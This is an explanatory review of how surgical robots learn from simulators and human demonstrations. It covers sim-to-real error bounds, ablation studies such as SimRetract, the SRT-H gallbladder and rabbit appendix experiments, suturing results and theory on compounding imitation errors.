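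The headline's "clinical validation" was an animal test, and CUHK describes the setting as pre-clinical. Neither the university's announcement nor the company's includes a success rate or the number of times the robot attempted each task in the pig. A test in one pig can show that a simulator-trained policy can work in living tissue, but not how often the policy would fail or how results would vary between animals.

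Several of the people involved also have an interest in the robot's success. The tests used Cornerstone's Sentire robot. Jerry Wang, a corresponding author, is a co-founder of the company and its chief technology officer. Samuel Au, another author, is its founder and chief executive and a professor at CUHK. A trial by an unconnected group would be stronger evidence, though these ties don't make the results wrong.

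Au also co-wrote the grasping study by Lin and colleagues, which does give numbers. They trained a single policy in simulation to grasp a range of surgical objects, including needles about 1 mm wide, and tested it on a phantom and on ex vivo pig stomach. It succeeded in 65% of attempts in each setting. The system used only the stereo endoscope, whereas the demonstration-trained policy from Kim and colleagues also needed small cameras on the instruments. Lin and colleagues argue that these cameras would require larger incisions and could easily get covered in blood.

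The 65% is lower than the near-perfect scores Kim and colleagues obtained, but Lin and colleagues' test was harder in some ways. The objects started in arbitrary positions, and the policy had to handle objects and grippers that weren't in its training. Lin and colleagues needed no demonstrations on a real robot, whereas Kim and colleagues recorded hundreds for each task.

### What simulated tissue leaves out

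A simulator needs a value for tissue stiffness, which nobody knows exactly for a particular patient. Inflammation or scarring can make the same organ much stiffer in one person than in another. Many models also treat tissue as linearly elastic, so that twice the pull gives twice the stretch, but real tissue tends to stiffen as it stretches. If the last 5 mm of a pull needs far more force than the first 5 mm, a policy trained on a linear model may tear the tissue with a movement that was safe in training. *Autonomous countertraction for secure field of view in laparoscopic surgery*, which applies reinforcement learning to keeping tissue under tension, raises the same doubt about earlier controllers that assumed linear elasticity.

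The robot often cannot sense the difference directly. Most reinforcement learning policies for surgery use vision alone, as Shahid and colleagues point out, so the policy has to infer the force from how the tissue looks.

Contact is also hard to simulate. In the tissue-flap exercise, the simulator attached the tissue to the gripper once the gripper was close enough. A real gripper can close on too little tissue or let it slip, and the policy had no practice with either. The real robot also has faults, including slack in its cables and inaccurate joint sensors.

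Deleting the elements of a tissue model that a blade touches doesn't fully simulate a cut, because a real cut can spread along a layer of tissue or open a hidden vessel. Blood then covers the target, and stopping the bleeding may be more urgent than finishing the task. Smoke from a heated instrument also obscures the camera's view. A policy trained in a simulator without blood or smoke gets no practice in working around them or deciding when to stop.

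Finally, simulated images look different from real ones. Real tissue is wet and reflects the endoscope's light, and its colour varies between patients. The object the robot needs fills only about 1% of the pixels in a typical surgical view, according to Lin and colleagues, so a policy can easily learn to rely on a feature of the simulated background that will be absent in the operating room.

### How small errors add up

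A result called the simulation lemma puts a limit on how much these differences can matter. It goes back to the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh. Let the state be everything about the scene that affects what happens next. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1 and is the same in the simulator as in reality. Suppose also that, for any state and action, the simulator's probability for any set of possible next states is wrong by at most δ. A common modern form of the lemma then says that for every policy π

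|J_real(π) − J_sim(π)| ≤ γδ / (1 − γ)²

J is the expected total reward, as before, and γ is the discount factor. The denominator is squared because an attempt with many steps has more chances to depart from the simulation, and each departure can affect all the reward that would have followed.

If the discount factor is 0.99, the largest possible total reward is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which is 100. With an error of δ = 0.001, the lemma limits the difference between the real and simulated totals to at most 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.01² = 9.9 points.

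A small error in the simulator can cause such a loss. Suppose the policy earns 1 point for every step in which it keeps the tissue under proper tension, with each step's point worth 1% less than the one before. In the simulator the tissue never slips, so the policy scores 100. In reality, the tissue has a 1 in 1,000 chance of slipping at each step, after which the policy earns nothing. Its expected score is then 1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.999), or about 91. If the chance of slipping is 1 in 100, the expected score is about 50, so the policy loses half its reward to an error that would be hard to detect by watching a few simulated steps.

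Longer tasks make this worse. With the discount factor of 0.995 used in LapGym, rewards further in the future count for more, so an error of 0.001 allows a difference of about 40 points out of a possible 200, or 20% of the maximum instead of 10%. A robot that performs well on a ten-second task in simulation may therefore need a much more accurate simulator for a ten-minute one.

Choosing the policy in the simulator can double the potential loss. At a discount factor of 0.99 and δ = 0.001, the simulator could overrate one policy by 9.9 points and underrate a better one by the same amount. If the program picks the policy with the highest simulated score, that policy could be up to 19.8 points worse in reality than the best one. Trial and error is good at finding actions that score well, including those that do so only because the simulated physics is wrong.

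The lemma gives a worst case, so the real loss can be much smaller. A simulator may get the liver's stiffness badly wrong without consequence if the robot never touches the liver. The bound is also hard to use because nobody can measure δ for every state of a living abdomen. It is almost useless when the state includes raw camera images, because a simulated picture practically never matches a real one pixel for pixel, which puts δ close to 1. To get a useful guarantee, researchers have to strip the policy's input of details that differ between simulation and reality.

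### Ways to reduce the gap

Domain randomisation handles quantities the programmer doesn't know by varying them during training. For each attempt, the simulator might choose a new tissue stiffness between half and twice the best estimate, along with new friction and lighting. A policy that sees several recent images can then learn to pull a little, observe how the tissue responds and adjust. The programmer hopes that the real patient will fall within the range. This approach can cope with uncertain stiffness, but it can't prepare the policy for something the simulator doesn't contain, such as bleeding. If the range is too wide, the policy may also become so cautious that it performs poorly on ordinary tissue, or may fail to learn the task.

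In image translation, a network learns from a collection of simulated pictures and a collection of real ones, then redraws each simulated picture in the style of the real ones. The two collections don't have to show the same scenes, which would be nearly impossible to arrange with soft tissue. Scheikl and colleagues used this method for their tissue-flap policy, which still did much worse on the real robot than in simulation. More realistic pictures don't correct errors in the mechanics of the simulated tissue or robot. The translation may also shift an edge slightly, which matters when the gripper has to come within 3 mm of a point.

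A third approach gives the policy an intermediate representation instead of the original picture. A mask keeps only the pixels that belong to an object, and a depth image gives the distance to each point. Both look much the same in simulation and reality, whatever the colour of the tissue. Lin and colleagues combine masks, depth and information about the state of the system in one small image, and enlarge the area around the object so that a thin needle doesn't disappear. They also use domain randomisation and conventional controllers, so it's unclear how much each measure contributed to their 65%.

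Intermediate representations move part of the problem to the software that produces them. If blood covers a needle and the software can't find it, the policy receives an empty or misleading mask. Training can prepare the policy for some of these errors, for example by including damaged masks, but the software still has to recognise the object.

Robots can also adjust to the tissue while they work. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Based Adaptive Control for Surgical Robotic Exposure Task on Deformable Tissues*, study how a robot can pull aside tissue that hides an organ or a tumour. They give gallbladder surgery as an example, where an assistant pulls the gallbladder to expose the area around its duct and artery. Their method uses a simulator but no reinforcement learning. A network learns from simulated tissue how pulling at a certain point will change the tissue's visible edge.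 This provides a starting estimate Ĵ of how far the edge moves for each movement of the instrument, which the robot corrects after every pull:

Ĵ_new = Ĵ − λ(Ĵ·Δq − Δw)Δqᵀ

Here Δq is the movement of the instrument, Δw is the movement of the tissue's edge that the camera observed, and λ determines how quickly the estimate changes. In the full method, Ĵ is a table of numbers, but a version with one number shows how it works. Suppose that in the simulator the edge moves 1 mm for every millimetre of pull. The real robot pulls 2 mm and the edge moves only 1 mm, which is 1 mm less than predicted. With λ = 0.1, the new estimate is 1 − 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 0.8. After another identical pull it is 0.68, and it keeps approaching the correct value of 0.5.

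Liu and colleagues tested the method on several deformable materials and ex vivo tissue without retraining the network. The robot doesn't need an accurate stiffness value before it starts. The safety limit is less reliable. The same network estimates the force on the tissue, and the controller changes course if the estimate exceeds a threshold. But the network learned to estimate force in a simulation of masses connected by simple springs, and the update rule corrects only the predicted movement. If the real tissue is much stiffer than the simulated tissue, the robot could pull too hard while the estimated force remains below the limit.

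### SimRetract and the missing mask

In most studies it's hard to tell which part of the method made transfer work. *SimRetract*, from October 2026, is unusually informative because Wang and colleagues removed one part at a time and tested each version both in simulation and on a real robot. The policy learned by imitation, without a reward, but all its demonstrations came from a simulator, so it had to cross the same gap between simulation and reality as a policy trained by trial and error in simulation.

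In open surgery, a surgeon pulls tissue aside with a retractor, a hand-held metal hook. The robot's task is to grasp the handle and keep the tissue in place after the surgeon lets go. A scripted program that knew the retractor's exact position produced 500 complete demonstrations, plus another 1,000 that started partway through, after a random disturbance, and showed how to recover. The program kept a demonstration only if the gripper hadn't pushed the retractor out of place and the grip was stable. It generated 216,000 candidate grasps from the retractor's shape, and fewer than 6% passed a physical test in the simulator.

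Wang and colleagues used these demonstrations to train an existing vision-language-action model. On the real robot, a separate program finds the retractor in the camera image and blacks out everything else. The model also receives depth, the robot's joint positions and the direction the flat side of the handle faces. To prepare the model for imperfect vision, they added random holes and errors to the masks during training and sometimes blanked the images near the end of the approach.

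Two surgeons set up 50 retractor positions on an artificial abdomen. The researchers recreated these positions for every version of the policy and gave each version one attempt per position. "Grasped" means the retractor stayed in the gripper after the surgeon let go, and "held" means the tissue also stayed where the surgeon had put it.

| Version of the policy | Grasped in simulation | Grasped on the real robot | Held on the real robot |
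|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 94% | 90% | 78% |
| Without the instrument mask | 88% | 22% | 12% |
| Without smoothed movement | 86% | 54% | 42% |
| Without a straight final approach | 84% | 68% | 36% |
| Without the direction of the handle | 84% | 76% | 58% |
| Without recovery demonstrations | 80% | 78% | 34% |
| With half the demonstrations | 82% | 58% | 18% |
| Without blanked images in training | 96% | 88% | 68% |

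Without the mask, the policy did only slightly worse in simulation but failed in most real attempts, presumably because it had learned to use parts of the simulated surroundings that looked different in the real room. Simulated and real results also differed for the version trained without blanked images, which had the best simulated score but did worse than the full method on the real robot.

Removing the recovery demonstrations reduced real grasps only from 90% to 78%, but the robot kept the tissue in place in just 34% of attempts. The gripper often moved the retractor while grasping it. Counting grasps alone would have missed most of the decline in performance.

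The full method also worked on retractors that the policy had never seen. It held the tissue in place in 64% of attempts with a similar flat-handled retractor and in 50% with a round-handled one. With the round handle, the gripper often stopped short. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy misjudged the handle as closer because its shape in the mask was wider, even though the policy also had the depth image.

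These results come from an artificial abdomen. The simulator contained no deforming tissue and represented successful retraction by the instrument's position alone. That was enough because the surgeon had already chosen where and how hard to pull, so the robot only had to grasp a rigid tool without moving it. The robot had no system for detecting an imminent collision during the approach. It succeeded in 39 of 50 attempts, so if the attempts were independent, the true rate of holding the tissue could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 87%.

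### How much evidence there is

Few studies test the same method both in simulation and on a real system. Shahid and colleagues reviewed 220 studies of reinforcement learning and imitation learning and found only seven that did. The tasks were tissue retraction, cutting and steering a guidewire through blood vessels. The success rate on the real system ranged from 50 percentage points lower than in simulation to 10 points higher. With so few studies and such different tasks, an average would mean little. The review may also miss recent work, since its abstract gives March 2026 as the end of its search and its methods section gives May 2025.

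Most of the evidence still comes from simulation. Shahid and colleagues found no report of a policy trained by reinforcement learning operating autonomously in a living person. Fewer than 3% of the applied studies reported explicit safety constraints, formal verification or tests designed around regulatory requirements.

Tests outside simulation have mainly involved single assisting steps. In SimRetract, a successful grasp took about ten seconds, and a surgeon had already decided what to expose. In the pig, the robot performed retraction, gauze picking and clipping as separate tasks under supervision. An operation joins many such steps, and each added step raises the chance that at least one will fail. A robot that completes each step 95% of the time would get through ten in a row only about 60% of the time, if failures were independent and nobody helped. Under the same assumptions, the grasping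 policy, which succeeded 65% of the time on pig stomach, would complete three grasps in a row about 27% of the time.

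## How does a robot learn from demonstrations, and what has it achieved?

People can record demonstrations on real tissue, so a robot that learns from them doesn't depend on a simulator to model tissue accurately. By late 2026, robots trained this way had clipped and cut the duct and artery of pig gallbladders outside the body and removed the appendix from three live rabbits. They were much less reliable at sewing.

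### Recording the movements

*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the recordings used to train SRT-H, the gallbladder robot that can take spoken corrections. Thirty times a second, a computer stored the same kinds of images and steering commands as in the tissue-lift recordings, along with the measured position and angle of each instrument tip and how far its jaws were open.

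Hand-held instruments leave only the video. They are still common: in a US sample from 2012 to 2019, surgeons used them for about three in four minimally invasive abdominal operations, according to *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*. The Seoul researchers who wrote this 2026 preprint built a logger that attaches to the instrument's shaft outside the patient. The instrument enters the abdomen through a trocar, a short tube that acts as a pivot, so the shaft can only tilt in two directions, roll, and slide in or out. A motion sensor measures the tilt and roll, and a magnetic sensor on the handle measures the jaw opening. An optical sensor measures the distance r from the logger to the trocar. If ℓ is the length of shaft from the logger to the tip, the depth of the tip is

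d = ℓ − r

With 300 mm of shaft, 180 mm of it outside the trocar, the tip is 120 mm inside.

In the first version of the logger, the angle readings arrived about 25 ms late and the depth reading 349 ms late, so at ten recorded steps a second, each angle was paired with a depth from about three steps earlier. To correct this, the researchers had a robot arm move the instrument in known patterns, measured each sensor's delay, and shifted the readings back by that amount. This reduced the depth error during movement from 2.69 mm to 1.36 mm. In later simulated tests, a policy trained on the corrected records lifted the appendix in 81% of attempts, compared with 19% for a policy trained on the uncorrected ones.

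### Relative movements in short sequences

Most of these policies output a movement relative to the instrument's current position. This made the difference between 10 successes and none in the tissue-lift experiment by Kim and colleagues. Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Surgical Robotic Manipulation with 3D Spatial Priors*, define the movement at time t as

aₜ = (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ, RₜᵀRₜ₊₁)

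Here p is the position of the instrument tip and R is a matrix that describes its orientation. The product RₜᵀRₜ₊₁ is the rotation that takes the tip from one orientation to the next. If the robot's inaccurate joint sensors place the tip 20 mm too far to the left at both moments, subtracting one position from the other removes the error. The jaw opening can stay an absolute value, because it doesn't depend on where the arm is.

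The policies also predict several movements at once, called an action chunk. The Seoul policy predicts 16 movements, which cover 1.6 seconds, carries out the first few, and then predicts again from a new image. Sheng and colleagues note that predicting only the next movement often makes the motion jittery. It also gives small errors more chances to compound. But the robot can't react to anything that happens while it carries out a chunk, so the chunk can't be too long.

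Researchers also have to decide what to leave out of the policy's input. The Seoul group recorded how far the jaws were open but left this out of the input. When they included it, the policy learned to keep closing the jaws if they were already closing. That rule predicts the recordings well but gives no information about when to start closing.

### When demonstrations differ

When demonstrators disagree, a diffusion policy, such as the one in the rabbit study, can keep their different paths separate. It learns to remove noise from a movement. During training, the program takes a recorded chunk a, adds random noise ε of strength σ, and trains the network to work out which noise it added. In simplified notation, training minimises

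E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(o, a + σε, σ)‖² ]

where ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise and o is the observation. To choose a movement, the policy starts with pure noise and cleans it up in a few steps, eight in the rabbit study.

Suppose again that half the demonstrators pass an obstacle 10 mm to the left and half 10 mm to the right. Partway through the cleaning, the path lies 4 mm to the left, and the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 5 mm. A left-hand path is about 25 times as likely to have produced this noisy path as a right-hand one, so the network's best estimate of the original path is about 9 mm to the left. The next steps pull the path further in that direction. With different starting noise, the policy would pass on the right.

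Other policies use transformers, networks that can relate any part of their input to any other part, such as a needle in one image and a gripper in another. Haworth, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested one, the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), in *SutureBot*. They trained it to minimise absolute error instead of squared error. Absolute error is smallest at the median, so if 60% of demonstrators pass on the left, the predicted path also goes left. In its original design, ACT also receives a code for the style of each demonstration during training, which lets it learn different ways of moving without blending them. In use, the code is fixed, so the robot keeps to one style.

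A simpler approach is to prevent some of the disagreement. To do this, Hansen and colleagues displayed boxes in the operator's headset to show where the instruments should be at the start and end of certain steps.

### Sewing from a plan

Before robots learned surgery from demonstrations, the best-known autonomous system for soft tissue, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), followed a plan. Developed by Axel Krieger's group, STAR joined two ends of intestine through small incisions in four live pigs in 2022. Its endoscope combined 3D imaging with near-infrared light, which showed markers on the tissue. The software used these images to plan where each stitch should go, and hand-written rules determined the order of actions, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*. *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* explains that a person approved the plan before STAR carried it out.

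*The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports that STAR placed and spaced its stitches more consistently than expert surgeons did in the same controlled setting. In live animals, however, STAR placed only about 66% of stitches correctly on the first attempt, according to *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer*.

A surgeon could inspect STAR's plan before the needle moved, which is harder with a learned policy that decides its motion two seconds at a time. But STAR needed specially marked tissue, and engineers would have to design new planning software for a different operation. With imitation learning, researchers can in principle keep the same software and record new demonstrations.

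### SRT-H: clipping and cutting on pig gallbladders

Krieger's group also developed SRT-H, which Kim and colleagues presented in *Science Robotics* in July 2025. The group's earlier robot performed single tasks lasting a few seconds, while SRT-H carries out a continuous 17-step part of gallbladder removal. It grasps the neck of the gallbladder, places three clips on the duct and cuts it, then clips and cuts the artery in the same way. The other eight steps are the instrument's return to its starting position after each clip or cut.

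The system uses two policies. Every three seconds, the high-level policy takes the five most recent endoscope images and produces a task instruction, such as placing the second clip on the left tube. It also produces a corrective instruction, such as moving the left gripper closer, and a flag indicating whether a correction is needed. If the flag is on, the low-level policy receives the corrective instruction; otherwise, it receives the task instruction. The low-level policy combines this instruction with images from the endoscope and instruments and outputs about two seconds of movement.

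To teach the corrections, the operator deliberately put the robot in a bad position, for example with the grippers misaligned, and then recorded how to recover and finish the step. During training, the flag was on for these recordings and off for ordinary ones. The recovery recordings made up 28% of all the demonstrations.

*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the high-level policy chose the right task instruction 97% of the time and the right flag 95% of the time. It chose the right correction, out of 18 kinds of movement, only 70% of the time, but a wrong correction need not ruin the operation because the policy chooses again three seconds later.

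SRT-H completed all 17 steps on all eight test gallbladders, none of which it had seen in training. It made mistakes but recovered from them. In one recording, the clip applier approaches both tubes at once, and a correction directs it to just one. In others, the clip applier overshoots the tube or the grasper misses the gallbladder, and the robot tries again. Krieger told Science Friday that nobody had to intervene in any of the eight procedures. In a demonstration, the robot also coped with red dye used in place of blood, though it had not seen the dye before.

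Kim and colleagues tested what each part of the system contributed by removing the corrective instructions, the cameras on the instruments, the fine-tuning of the high-level policy, or the division into two policies. They compared success rate, time taken and recovery from errors, and concluded that the two-level design makes the robot better at recovering.

The researchers also made a preliminary comparison between SRT-H and an expert surgeon. They modified the instruments to go through the motions without clipping or cutting, so the surgeon and the robot could work on the same tissue. SRT-H moved its instruments a shorter distance and more smoothly than the surgeon but took nearly 41% longer. Smooth movement is a sign of skill in people, but it doesn't measure whether a clip would hold.

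People did much of the surrounding work, including loading every clip and changing the instruments while the robot paused. In the training recordings, they had already separated the duct and artery and obtained the critical view of safety, a difficult and important part of the operation. They also excluded the roughly 10% of tissues with unusual anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct or branched. The organs didn't bleed or move with breathing. Eight successes in eight attempts are encouraging for this part of the operation under these conditions, but too few to rule out a substantial failure rate.

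### Who taught SRT-H, and with what?

Accounts of the training data differ. Hansen and colleagues count 13,188 ordinary demonstrations and 5,155 recoveries from 34 pig tissues, and Kim and colleagues also give a total of about 18,000. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* gives about 16,000 labelled sequences and 17 hours of data, perhaps because training used only some of the recordings. The average demonstration lasted about four seconds and covered a single step, not a whole operation.

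Operators could record hundreds of demonstrations on one gallbladder because most demonstrations didn't damage it. They used clips that didn't lock and stopped the scissors before the blades closed. The researchers then edited the recorded jaw movements so that the scissors appeared to close.

Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig* says the robot was trained on videos of Johns Hopkins surgeons, and heise online's *Surgical robot performs gallbladder surgery independently* also describes training on videos. Both omit the recorded instrument movements, which the low-level policy learned to reproduce. Two research assistants trained by a surgical resident, not surgeons, gave the demonstrations, and one of them recorded 94% of the total. SRT-H's success therefore shows that a robot can reproduce a well-taught routine, but not that it has absorbed the judgement of experienced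 surgeons.

Some researchers try to learn from video alone by estimating the instruments' movements from the picture. The Seoul group cites position errors of 6 to 12 mm for two such methods. On the group's own equipment, estimating the position of the instrument's shaft from the endoscope image gave a median error of 10.7 mm, while the logger measured depth to within about 1.4 mm. In simulation, a depth error of 2.7 mm was enough to prevent most lifts.

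### Working without cameras on the instruments

Sheng and colleagues developed a policy that gets depth from the stereo endoscope alone, to avoid the instrument cameras that SRT-H needs. They took an existing network that reconstructs 3D scenes from pairs of photographs and trained it further on 30,000 computer-generated pairs of surgical images, which came with the exact 3D position of every point. The network still reconstructed organs poorly from real surgical images, so they added real recordings to the training data, with depths estimated by another network.

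The policy then learned from demonstrations, using the 3D information inside this network instead of ordinary image features. Sheng and colleagues recorded 180 demonstrations of a peg-picking exercise, and also tested the policy on knot tying and on dissecting organs outside the body. They report that it outperformed earlier methods without added cameras. The approach uses simulation only to teach the robot to see, so it doesn't need a simulator that reproduces how tissue stretches or tears.

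### From a surgeon's hands to live rabbits

The Seoul group's robot also worked with an endoscope alone, and it cut living tissue. The group aimed to remove a rabbit's appendix with two general-purpose robot arms. One arm grasps the appendix and lifts it. The other closes the jaws of a second instrument on the tissue and cuts it with an electric current.

The researchers began by having two surgeons record 533 demonstrations, 74 minutes in total, on appendixes from dead rabbits placed in an artificial abdomen. They used the recordings to train 31 versions of the policy, then compared the versions in a simulator built from depth-camera recordings of the same scene. Each version made 16 attempts of 15 seconds. An attempt counted as a full approach if the robot lifted the appendix, reached the right place with the second instrument and closed the jaws on the tissue. An attempt failed if an instrument's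 shaft strayed more than 10 mm from the pivot point at the trocar, which happened when the policy pushed too hard on tissue or drove the instrument into its surroundings.

One choice concerned the part of the policy that interprets images, a large network already trained on general pictures. The group could leave this network unchanged or let the surgical demonstrations adjust some of its layers. Adjusting more layers made the policy better at predicting the surgeons' recorded movements, but usually less safe:

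| Groups of layers adjusted | Prediction error | Safety violations in simulation | Full approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.152 | 6% | 44% |
| Last one | 0.148 | 19% | 81% |
| Last two | 0.146 | 19% | 50% |
| Last three | 0.143 | 56% | 38% |
| Last four | 0.142 | 69% | 31% |

In this series, the policy with the lowest prediction error was the most dangerous. Removing the correction for sensor delays also lowered the prediction error, from 0.148 to 0.138, but the policy then usually failed to lift the appendix. Like the cloning objective L, prediction error doesn't measure the results of the policy's own movements.

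The differences in prediction error were small, and all the violations occurred in a simulator that used typical values for tissue stiffness instead of measured ones. The preprint also describes the version with no adjusted layers as never closing its jaws on tissue, which is hard to reconcile with a full-approach rate of 44%. Only the winning version, with one group of layers adjusted, was tested on the real robot. It had violations in 19% of attempts in simulation but none in about 18 minutes of operation on a dead rabbit, so the simulator may have exaggerated the danger of the other versions too. Still, the results are a strong reason not to select a surgical policy by prediction error alone.

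For the live tests, the group trained the winning design again from scratch. A surgeon operated on four live rabbits with ordinary instruments fitted with loggers. The researchers discarded 154 of the 1,003 recordings, mostly for poor sensor data, which left 849 demonstrations lasting 135 minutes in total. Nearly all were rehearsals without electric current. The surgeon could cut through each rabbit's appendix only once, so at most four demonstrations included a real cut. Starting instead from the policy trained on dead tissue reduced the prediction error when the group used a quarter of the new data, but made almost no difference with half or all of it.

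The group then tested the policy on four other live rabbits in a single day. The surgeon positioned the instruments and handed over control. In three rabbits, the policy grasped, lifted and divided the appendix in one continuous attempt lasting 15 to 34 seconds, without the surgeon touching the instruments. In the fourth, the robot arm was in an unsuitable position at the handover and its controller stopped it before the policy could act, so the surgeon finished by hand. All four animals were alive a week later.

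The policy therefore completed every operation it started, but a hospital would still have to count the fourth case as a failure of the system. The first author and several co-authors also have ties to Rosota, a Seoul company. But the robot cut living tissue with an electric current, which SRT-H and the simulator-trained policies in the Hong Kong pig test had not done.

The surgeon also had to tell the policy which phase of the operation it was in: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the cut, or cutting. The policy's input covers only the last 0.2 seconds, so it has no record of what it has already done. The researchers had trained a separate network to recognise the phase from video, but its answer matched the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time in the live rabbits. On the dead rabbit, it had typically jumped to the final phase within about 11 seconds. SRT-H's high-level policy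 made these decisions itself, though on tissue and camera images much like those it had trained on.

### Suturing and larger datasets

Sewing a wound combines delicate contact with a long sequence of steps, and it is still hard for robots that learn from demonstrations. Haworth and colleagues recorded 1,890 demonstrations of picking up a needle, passing it through a silicone wound and tying a knot, including 454 that started from a failure. ACT completed three of 10 sutures from start to finish. Three larger models that other groups had pretrained on general data (π0, GR00T N1 and OpenVLA-OFT) completed none.

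ACT picked up the needle in nine of 10 attempts, drove it through the wound in eight, pulled it clear in four and tied the knot in nine. If the steps were independent, it would finish about 26% of sutures, close to the three in 10 it achieved. Its trouble pulling the needle clear was enough to spoil most attempts. It picked up the needle three times in 10 under unfamiliar lighting and once in 10 with unfamiliar instruments. It completed no sutures in either case.

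The policies were fairly accurate when they did get the needle through. When a person marked the intended entry and exit points on the endoscope image, ACT missed the entry point by an average of 1.3 mm, compared with 3.2 mm without the marks. Haworth and colleagues measured the error with ultraviolet ink, which was invisible to the robot while it sewed.

More varied training data might make such policies less fragile. Nelson, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined recordings from more than 50 institutions and 20 kinds of robot into a 780-hour collection, *Open-H-Embodiment*. Operations on people account for 499 of these hours, nearly all from one manufacturer, CMR Surgical. Only three hours come from live animals. The researchers used the surgical recordings to train GR00T-H, a vision-language-action model based on a general robot model from Nvidia, where several of them work.

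On the silicone suturing test, GR00T-H completed five of 20 sutures after further training on the task. The other three models, ACT, LingBot-VA and the original Nvidia model, completed none. ACT had finished three of 10 in the earlier test, but Nelson and colleagues explain that the instruments had since worn and that they had replaced the cameras on them. GR00T-H seems to have tolerated these changes better, which matters for a robot in daily use, but the result doesn't show that it sews better than ACT on equipment in its original condition.

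GR00T-H also did better with a new wound shape and new lighting. It succeeded in 54% of individual steps, compared with 30% for the original Nvidia model and 5% for ACT. With about two hours of suturing demonstrations, GR00T-H and ACT both averaged about 47%. With six hours, GR00T-H reached 73% and ACT 50%.

Nelson and colleagues then tested GR00T-H on pork belly, dividing a suture into 29 steps. They tested each step separately, 10 times, so its average success rate of 64% is for single steps, not whole sutures. GR00T-H picked up the needle and tied the knots every time, but it opened the wound in only four of 10 attempts. The two steps that involved cutting the thread succeeded in two and three of 10 attempts. If the steps were independent, these two cuts alone would limit the robot to completing 6% of sutures.

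The Seoul group also trained GR00T-H on its rabbit demonstrations and tested it in the simulator. GR00T-H lifted the appendix in half the attempts but never made a full approach, and none of the 24 saved versions closed the instrument's jaws on tissue. Only about one of the 780 hours in the Open-H collection came from hand-held instruments, so the movements may have been too unfamiliar. The group's own smaller policy, trained on the same 533 demonstrations, made a full approach in 81% of attempts, but the comparison favoured it because it received the correct phase from the simulator and GR00T-H did not.

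## Where does copying break down, and how do corrections repair it?

A policy trained on demonstrations learns what to do in the situations its demonstrators reached. Suppose a robot moves its gripper 3 mm too far to the left. The next camera image differs slightly from those in the recordings, so the next movement is likely to be worse, and the image after that differs even more. Researchers call this compounding error. They can reduce it by recording what a person does in the situations the robot reaches. Other failures come from what the recordings contain or leave out, and these need different remedies.

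### How small errors grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose a task has T steps, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1, where 1 is the worst. In situations that the demonstrator reached, the policy chooses a wrong action with probability e. In the worst case, one wrong action leaves the policy lost for the rest of the attempt, at full cost for every step. If the first error comes at step t, it costs at most T − t + 1. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

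e · [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = e · T(T + 1)/2

which is never more than eT². With e = 0.001 and T = 100, the sum is about 5 and the simpler bound eT² is 10. Only about one attempt in ten contains an error, but an attempt that goes wrong loses about half its steps on average. If the task is twice as long, roughly twice as many attempts go wrong and each loses twice as many steps.

The bound is much lower for a policy that has learned to act in the situations it reaches itself. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proved that if such a policy errs with probability e in its own situations, the extra cost is at most

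u · e · T

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 1, the extra cost in the example is at most 0.1 instead of 10. If recovering from a mistake adds five steps' worth of cost, the limit is 0.5. If even the demonstrator can't recover, u can be as large as 100, and the limit is 10 again.

Surgery includes both kinds of mistake. If a gripper is a few millimetres off target in open space, a surgeon can quickly correct it, so u is small. If the robot cuts the main bile duct, no later movement can undo the injury. Training on situations the robot itself gets into therefore helps most with mistakes that someone can still correct. The value of e may also be higher than in ordinary cloning, because the policy has to act correctly in a wider range of situations.

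### Reliability over a whole procedure

Reliability per step matters even more in a long procedure, such as the 17-step part of gallbladder removal that SRT-H performs. If the steps are independent and the robot can't recover from a failure, a robot that succeeds at each step 95% of the time would complete all 17 steps only about 42% of the time (0.95¹⁷). At 99% per step, it would complete them about 84% of the time. To complete them 95% of the time, it would need about 99.7% reliability at each step.

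If the robot detects every failure and can retry once with the same chance of success, the success rate of each step rises from 95% to 99.75%, and the whole procedure succeeds about 96% of the time. A robot that can recover may therefore need much less accuracy in each movement, as long as failed attempts do no damage.

### When plain cloning is enough

Many researchers saw the squared growth as a basic weakness of cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that plain cloning can often avoid it, because the harm from errors depends on how they are spread over episodes. Suppose a policy makes 100 errors in 1,000 episodes of 100 steps each, an error rate of 0.001 per step. The errors may ruin 100 episodes if each falls in a different one, but they ruin only one if they all fall in the same episode.

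Foster and colleagues studied cloning with the likelihood objective and proved that this kind of training limits the share of episodes in which the policy departs from the demonstrator at all. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, the loss of reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of complete demonstrations, R is the largest possible total reward, and |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from. The number of steps doesn't appear in the formula. With 1,000 demonstrations, a million possible policies and δ = 0.05, the loss is at most 14% of the maximum reward, whether an episode has 100 steps or 10,000. A real network has far more than a million possible settings, so the example shows only how the formula works. If every step can earn a point, R grows with the length of the task, so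 the loss can grow in proportion to the length but not to its square.

Foster and colleagues also tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. Longer tasks didn't increase the gap between the policy and its demonstrator.

The result requires that the set of possible policies include one that acts exactly like the demonstrator, and that the policy use the same parameters at every step. Under these conditions, interactive methods can't, in general, improve on cloning, though they can if each step has a separate policy.

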